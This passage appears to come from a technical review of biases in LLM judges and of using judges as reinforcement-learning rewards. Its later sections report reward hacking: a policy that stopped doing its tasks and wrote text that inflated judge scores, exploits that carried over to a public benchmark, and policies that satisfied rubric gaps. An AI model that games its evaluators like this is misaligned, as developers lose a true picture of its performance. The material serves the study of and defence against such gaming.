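| Better answer first, wrong | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Better answer second, right | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
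| Better answer second, wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The judge earns the largest reward for a correct verdict when the responses appear in the order it usually gets wrong. The next table compares the position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench of the same 7-billion-parameter judge trained in different ways on about 10,000 pairs.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% |
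| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Both orders in one group | 56.9% | 81.1% |
| Both orders in one group, without the same-order part | 49.1% | 69.4% |

Grouping the orders halved the training time compared with treating them as separate examples. The five-point lead in accuracy amounts to only about 18 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, but the method also led by three points on a new set of 1,483 pairs. J1's reward for being right in both orders has a similar purpose.

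Developers can also remove position bias without retraining by running the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the probabilities. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with the one-pass judges, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Every prompt in their tests already told the judge to ignore the order, so that instruction alone is not enough.

### Style and fluency

To test for a bias towards fluent writing, developers can collect answers that experts consider bad and see how many get high scores. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this on one held-out part of LMCA, using the 100 critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower.

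| Author of the weak critique | Critiques | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before | Scored 0.9 or above after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the judge gave near-perfect scores to about 17 worthless critiques written by models and four written by people. After training on expert ratings, it made none of these errors. Part of this change could come from the judge giving lower scores in general, but that would not explain the improvement in ranking described earlier.

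The gap between model-written and human-written critiques has two possible explanations. The untrained judge may have treated the fluency and confidence of model prose as signs of quality, in which case training may simply have taught it to discount them. Alternatively, the gap may come from how the critiques in LMCA were selected. Model judges helped choose the model-written ones, which favoured weak critiques that models tend to overrate, so the judge would have overrated them more often whatever their style. This selection was fairly mild, and nobody chose the critiques to fool this particular judge.

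Both explanations may be partly right. But the untrained judge also gave weak human-written critiques an average score of 0.62, so a bias toward model style can't be its only problem. A cleaner test would be to have a model rewrite the weak human critiques in its own style, without changing their claims, and see whether their scores rise.

Tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut the typical one-pass judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were about as sensitive. These results probably overstate the bias, because both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an angry rewrite can easily spoil. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so people would need to rate the same answers to show how much of the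 effect is error by the judges. Some judges even reward answers with no content.

One remedy is to train on examples in which style changes but quality doesn't. *FairJudge* alters the order, length and formatting of answers, then uses DPO to train the judge to prefer judgments that stay the same over ones that change. Without this stage, its F1 score fell by 8 points on its own benchmark (from 67.6 to 59.6), but by only 0.7 and 2.1 points on two other test sets. These figures measure overall agreement with the labels, so they don't show how much each bias shrank.

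### Wording

A judge that has memorised phrases from its training data should do worse when someone rewords the test. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this with rewritten critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the original model. Its scores for the rewritten critiques were also very close to its scores for the original critiques.

Translation into Mandarin gave less clear results. The judge trained for three passes did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. Longer training seems to help, but the team tried it on only one test set.

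| Judge, tested on the fourth split | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After three passes | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After twelve passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

After twelve passes, the judge was almost as accurate in Mandarin as in English, although its training critiques were in English. This is good evidence that it didn't just learn English phrases.

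A judge can give stable scores under paraphrase without evaluating the content of an argument. Scores based on a critique's length, the number of points it makes or how confident it sounds would be stable, because a paraphrase usually preserves all of these. A judge that gave every critique 0.5 would be stable too. Paraphrasing barely changed the untrained model's scores, yet the model gave 29% of the worthless model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more.

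The reverse test, which changes the content but keeps the wording nearly the same, is more informative. For example, if a critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia wrongly places the hidden "ought" in the first premise, changing "first" to "second" should raise its score from near 0 to near 1. If the score barely changes, the judge is responding to something other than the content.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether judges notice flawed reasoning by breaking the reasoning in the better answer while keeping its conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 35% of the flaws, and the 2026 language models missed between 2% and 10%. But the flaws were often absurd. For example, one solution divided a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A judge that catches this could still miss a subtle error, so small edits make a better test.

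### Length

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as

accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% has a length bias of 20 points. A negative result means that it favours short answers.

Judges used to favour long answers, but recent ones often do the opposite. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, padding the worse answer changed 16% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, mostly in favour of the padded answer. This hardly affected the 2026 language models, but padding the better answer changed 10% to 19% of their verdicts. Some penalty for padding is reasonable when both answers are correct, as they were in these tests. The penalty becomes a problem when it leads a judge to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward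 models on grade-school problems and found that newer ones can overcorrect in this way.

Length is harder to interpret in real reasoning traces, because a long trace may contain much wandering. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared traces from a newly trained model with those from a baseline. When both reached the right answer, the judge preferred the new model's trace 82.7% of the time if it was much shorter and 20.0% if it was much longer. The paper attributes this to directness, but a judge that penalized traces just for being long would produce the same pattern.

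A judge model that prefers the right answer may be responding to its length rather than its correctness. Pairing short right answers with long wrong ones, and the reverse, shows which. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds its test this way. In training, making the longer answer right in half of the pairs stops length from predicting the label.

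### The judge's own model family

A judge may favour answers from its own model family, such as Qwen or Llama. That family may also write better answers, so comparing the judge's support for its own family with its support for others doesn't isolate the bias. Awuni and colleagues show how misleading this comparison can be by having models from four open families judge one another's answers, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

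| Family | Own judge's support for its answers | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the scores that different judges gave the same answers shows that Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. The first two columns of scores suggest a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but those columns also reflect answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest.

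The judges' preference for answers from their own model family remained after Awuni and colleagues accounted for human ratings of the answers. Familiarity may explain much of it, since text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges per token. The judges were 2024 models that often reversed their verdicts when the answers swapped positions. These reversals counted as ties, which may have hidden some of the preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same kind of bias in Claude and GPT judges after controlling for quality.

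The median gap between neighbouring models near the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.09 points, so a few points can decide a close comparison. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being compared, or a panel drawn evenly from several families. If trusted ratings exist, developers can instead compare them with the judge's scores for its own family, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does for models judging their own answers.

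### Deference to a stated answer

Prompts to a judge often contain someone else's opinion, such as an earlier score or a reference answer. To test for deference, developers can add a false opinion and see whether the verdict follows it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. The judge scored the work 0.99 without any outside opinion, but only 0.70, a failing score, after a supposed expert wrongly flagged a problem.

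A broader test is to tell the judge that most people prefer the worse answer. This had little effect on the 2026 language models, but converting a model into a one-pass judge may make it more likely to defer to such a claim. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two one-pass judges built on it changed 26 and 27. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the extra training, the missing explanation or the form of the request. Anyone who trains a one-pass judge should run this test before and after training.

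Written reasoning makes a judge somewhat less prone to bias. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, a small Qwen model kept its verdict despite a claim that the majority disagreed in 91.8% of cases with thinking on, compared with 86.6% with it off. But the written explanation may leave out what changed the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as new or old, and the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by up to 30 points, though its explanations usually didn't mention them.

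Warning a judge about a bias or shortcut doesn't reliably prevent it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges given a record of whether documents were up to date missed problems they had caught from the text alone. For three of the four judges, a warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the catches but also brought back the false alarms the record had prevented. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore a suggested number doesn't remove the number's influence. It is safer to get the judge's verdict before showing it anyone else's.

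Testers need a different test for a reference answer, because the judge is supposed to follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. For philosophical arguments, a tester could add "most philosophers accept this objection" to a weak critique. The score shouldn't rise, because LMCA's rubric gives no credit for such appeals.

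### An order of checks

A new judge should first go through the checks that take the least effort, on material similar to what it will judge. With 500 pairs, a measured change of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

1. Send every prompt twice to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.
2. If the judge compares answers, swap them.
3. Make small edits that turn a sound argument into an unsound one. The score should fall.
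4. Paraphrase and translate the text. The score should stay about the same.
5. Change the length and tone of the better answer, then of the worse one.
6. Add a false majority view or expert opinion to the prompt.
7. If the judge will compare models, have judges from other families score the same answers.
8. After fixing any bias, repeat all the checks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can push a model trained on the judge's scores towards exploiting another.

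## Using the judge as a training reward

A judge that is right 98% of the time on a fixed test can still be a poor reward. The test measures the judge's accuracy on answers collected in advance, but the answers change during training because reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write whatever scored well. If one kind of bad answer gets high scores, the policy writes more of it, and an error that was rare in the test can become the judge's most common one. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward exploitation.

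### How rare errors become common

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time. A test with 1,000 answers would contain about one such answer, so the flaw would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from its exposure, the number of times per training step that the policy can expect a reward for it:

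exposure = *N* · *p* · *f*

Here *N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of answers with the flaw, and *f* is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the first flaw should spread sooner.

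Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

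The policy never exploited a judge on easy problems, probably because GRPO measures each answer's reward against the others in its group. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer if it accepts six. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one with a reward, so it has a large effect on training.

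These experiments are better evidence of which flaw spreads first than of how often exploitation happens. The original policy produced answers that exploited a flaw only 19 times in about 175,000, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its earlier fine-tuning data. Three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation. Blocking a single flaw helped little. When the researchers blocked the first exploited flaw in two of the runs, another spread only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

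Some imperfect judges work well as rewards. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of judges to apply a rubric to each answer. Three frontier models then scored the trained policies. Policies trained with an inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, came within about one point of the best result on average, at an estimated 1.2% of the frontier models' grading cost.

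But agreement with the frontier models didn't reliably identify the good judges. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 for agreement, yet training with Gemma gave some of the best policies and training with Qwen3 8B made policies worse. A fixed test can therefore rule out very weak judges, but a developer has to train a policy with a judge to find out whether it is safe to use as a reward.

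### When nobody can check the answers

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale tested judges as training rewards on general requests that have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores.

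Some judges scored answers directly, while others were trained first to imitate the large model's written reasoning and then with GRPO. The researchers used each judge as the reward for three small policies and regularly had both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b score answers to 1,000 new requests. The table shows the main results. The agreement measure corrects for chance, as kappa does, and 100 means perfect agreement.

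| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Training judge's scores | gpt-oss-120b's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rise to near the maximum | Rise, then collapse |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rise to near the maximum | Rise, then collapse |
| Reasoning judge, 8 billion, GRPO only | 86.0 | Rise to near the maximum | Rise, then collapse |
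| Reasoning judge, 4 billion, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rise to near the maximum | Keep rising |
| Reasoning judge, 8 billion, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rise to near the maximum | Keep rising |

The small reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the large direct scorer did, but policies trained on the small judge's scores kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b's grades. Using a larger direct scorer only delayed the collapse, and penalising the policy for moving away from its original version didn't prevent it either.

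Reading the answers casts doubt on the reasoning judges' large apparent advantage. The researchers inspected about 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge. They found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote text that led the judge to treat its answers as good. The judges' instructions already warned about such text. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target this behaviour specifically, it still gave the answers high scores.

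The policies exploited both kinds of judge, but their exploits also worked on gpt-oss-120b only when the judge had learned to imitate that model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to be effective. A less encouraging possibility is that the reasoning judges copied the model's blind spots along with its reasoning, so exploits that worked on them would also work on it.

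The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The table shows the scores of two Llama 3.1 8B policies, one trained with a pointwise reasoning judge and one with a pairwise one, alongside those of models from 2025.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
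| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 72.5% | 47.9% |

These scores show that an exploit learned from one judge can work on a model from another family, with different prompts and a different way of scoring. They don't mean that a small Llama model learned to write almost as well as o3. Policies built on the other two base models scored lower, so training may not always produce an exploit that transfers this well. But a developer who saw only the training reward, gpt-oss-120b's scores and the benchmark would have concluded that training had gone very well.

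### Gaps in the rubric

A policy can also raise its score by exploiting what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from errors by the judge. They trained a policy on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria, and had three frontier models check the answers during training.

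One study measured exploitation as the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Exploitation was lower with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, where the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

Training with the strong judge didn't make the medical policy's answers better overall. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

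Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. With weak judges, the gap stopped narrowing around when the frontier models' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but the frontier models in this comparison were still applying the rubric, so the signal wouldn't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

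### Rewarding reasoning that helps a second model

One way to limit exploitation is to tie the judge's score to something the policy can't achieve just by writing reasoning that the judge scores highly. In TraceLift, Han and colleagues split problem-solving between two models. The policy being trained is the planner, which writes the reasoning. A frozen executor reads it and writes the final answer or program. The scorer they trained on damaged reasoning gives the trace a quality score *q* between 0 and 1.

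They then measure how much the trace helps the executor. The executor tries the problem three times with the trace and three times without it, and the help *u* is the difference between its two success rates:

*u* = success rate with the trace − success rate without it

reward = 0.5 · (task success) + 0.5 · *q* · *u*

Task success comes from an answer key or a program's tests. The next table works through the product *q* · *u* for five traces.

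| Trace | Quality *q* | Successes with and without | Help *u* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and helpful | 0.9 | 3 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Poor and slightly helpful | 0.2 | 2 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Good but unnecessary | 0.9 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Good score but harmful | 0.9 | 0 and 1 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| Poor and harmful | 0.2 | 0 and 1 | −0.33 | −0.07 |

When quality and help are both low, the product is close to zero. When help is negative, the product is negative too, so a trace that gets a high quality score but misleads the executor loses reward. But if two traces lower the executor's success rate equally, the one with the higher quality score loses more, so training can favour the worse reasoning. The quality score has no effect when the trace doesn't change the executor's success rate, as on every problem the executor always solves.

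Han and colleagues compared TraceLift with rewarding task success alone. The table shows average accuracy across four benchmarks in each subject.

| Model | Code: untrained | Code: success only | Code: TraceLift | Maths: untrained | Maths: success only | Maths: TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.49% | 52.28% | 54.89% | 46.51% | 64.72% | 69.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.81% | 32.49% | 34.45% | 12.74% | 22.13% | 23.82% |
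| Qwen3-4B | 64.74% | 65.88% | 68.32% | 71.20% | 71.50% | 72.34% |

TraceLift won in every case, usually by one to three points. The largest gain, 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, comes disproportionately from SVAMP, where accuracy rose from 68.7% to 89.7%. When the researchers trained all the model's parameters instead of a LoRA adapter, the lead in mathematics shrank to 1.8 points. TraceLift's planner wrote traces averaging 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the planner rewarded for success alone, so longer traces don't explain its lead.

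In ablations with Qwen2.5-7B on code, adding the quality score without multiplying it by help gave 51.55%, worse than ignoring quality. Using only the product of the two, without the reward for task success, gave 52.69%. These results support tying the judge's score to an outside measure of success.

TraceLift's results don't show how much the judge itself adds, because Han and colleagues didn't test a reward based on task success and how much a trace helps, without the quality score. Such a reward would differ little from task success measured over more attempts, since GRPO ignores any amount subtracted equally from all the traces for a problem. Some of TraceLift's gain may therefore come from measuring success more precisely. The evaluation also covers only final results, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

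### Checking claims against a chess engine

In some fields, a program can check the reasoning itself, so no judge is needed. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial traces in a fixed format that lists candidate moves with claims about captures, likely continuations and the chance of winning. A program can then extract each claim and compare it with Stockfish's analysis. Stockfish is a strong chess engine.

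The reward is

*R* = *R*_format + *R*_accuracy + *λ* Σₖ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

where *r*ₖ measures how accurate the policy is on one type of claim, the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1, and *λ* sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights shift during training towards the claims that the policy still gets wrong. Otherwise it could earn most of the reasoning reward from easy claims, such as whether a move captures a piece.

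The table compares this method with GRPO that rewards only the format and the chosen move. A trace is consistent if its final choice is the move rated highest in the trace.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Error in claimed chance of winning | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewarding moves | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
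| Qwen3-8B | Rewarding moves and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rewarding moves | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rewarding moves and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding moves alone more than doubled accuracy but badly damaged the reasoning. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama-based model chose a move that contradicted its own analysis. Checking the claims in the reasoning fixed this problem and had little effect on accuracy. Uesato and colleagues found much the same in 2022. Process and outcome training gave similar answers but very different reasoning.

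A test on GSM8K with a much smaller model gave the same pattern. Final accuracy was about 76% with or without checks on the reasoning, but the checks raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8% to 90.5%. Part of this improvement is expected, because the reward directly targets what the researchers measured. The method also works only for claims that a program can extract and check. Stockfish can test a claimed chance of winning, but it can't assess a general explanation of why a plan is sound.

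### Learning to judge before learning to solve

Training a model as a judge can improve its own problem-solving even if its judgments never serve as a reward. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 113,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For the first 145 steps of reinforcement learning, the model judged solutions written by its starting version and by another model, and received a reward for each correct verdict. For the next 105 steps, it solved problems itself and received a reward for each correct answer. The baseline was the same starting model trained to solve problems for all 250 steps.

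| Training | Maths accuracy | Average length in maths | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 tokens | 73.7% |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 tokens | 77.8% |
| Both, mixed at first, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 tokens | 75.0% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 tokens | 78.1% |

When the model learned to judge first, its accuracy in mathematics rose by 3.7 points and its solutions became much shorter. On MATH-500, where the model was already close to perfect, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.2% and average length fell by 71%. Duo and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise errors abandons bad approaches sooner. In support of this, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction, became less frequent during the second stage.

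The JudgeRLVR paper argues that the order of the stages is essential, but its results support this only outside mathematics. In mathematics, starting with a mix of the two tasks worked almost as well, while in other subjects judging alone accounted for nearly all the improvement. JudgeRLVR still checks final answers against an answer key, so it avoids the risk of the model exploiting a judge, but it can't be used directly where no key exists.

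### Rewarding philosophical argument

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* doesn't use its judge to train a model to write better arguments. It describes this as the natural next step, with reward hacking expected "to be a major challenge".

There is good reason to doubt that this judge would work as a training reward. It is a direct scorer, and policies trained with direct scorers collapsed in the Meta and Yale study. It was also trained on only a few hundred critiques. It no longer gave near-perfect scores to any of the 58 worthless model-written critiques described earlier, but a judge that gave such scores to 5% of worthless critiques would still have about a one in 20 chance of giving none to those 58. If a policy wrote 256 worthless critiques per training step, that error rate would produce about 13 near-perfect scores at every step, and training would make the kinds of critiques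 that earned them more common.

The methods that anchor rewards in mathematics, code and chess don't carry over easily to philosophical arguments. No engine can check whether an objection to utilitarianism succeeds, and there is no answer key for measuring whether the objection helped a second model. It might be possible to adapt TraceLift to a narrower task, in which a model assesses an existing LMCA critique and earns a reward if its assessment helps a fixed model predict the expert's rating. Nobody has tested this, and it would train a model to evaluate arguments instead of writing them.

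For new arguments, the best available safeguard is to have experts read a sample of the policy's highest-scoring work throughout training. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating 50 short critiques would take one expert about 4 to 13 hours. A stronger model can't fully replace these readers, because gpt-oss-120b kept raising the Llama policy's scores after the policy had stopped doing its tasks.
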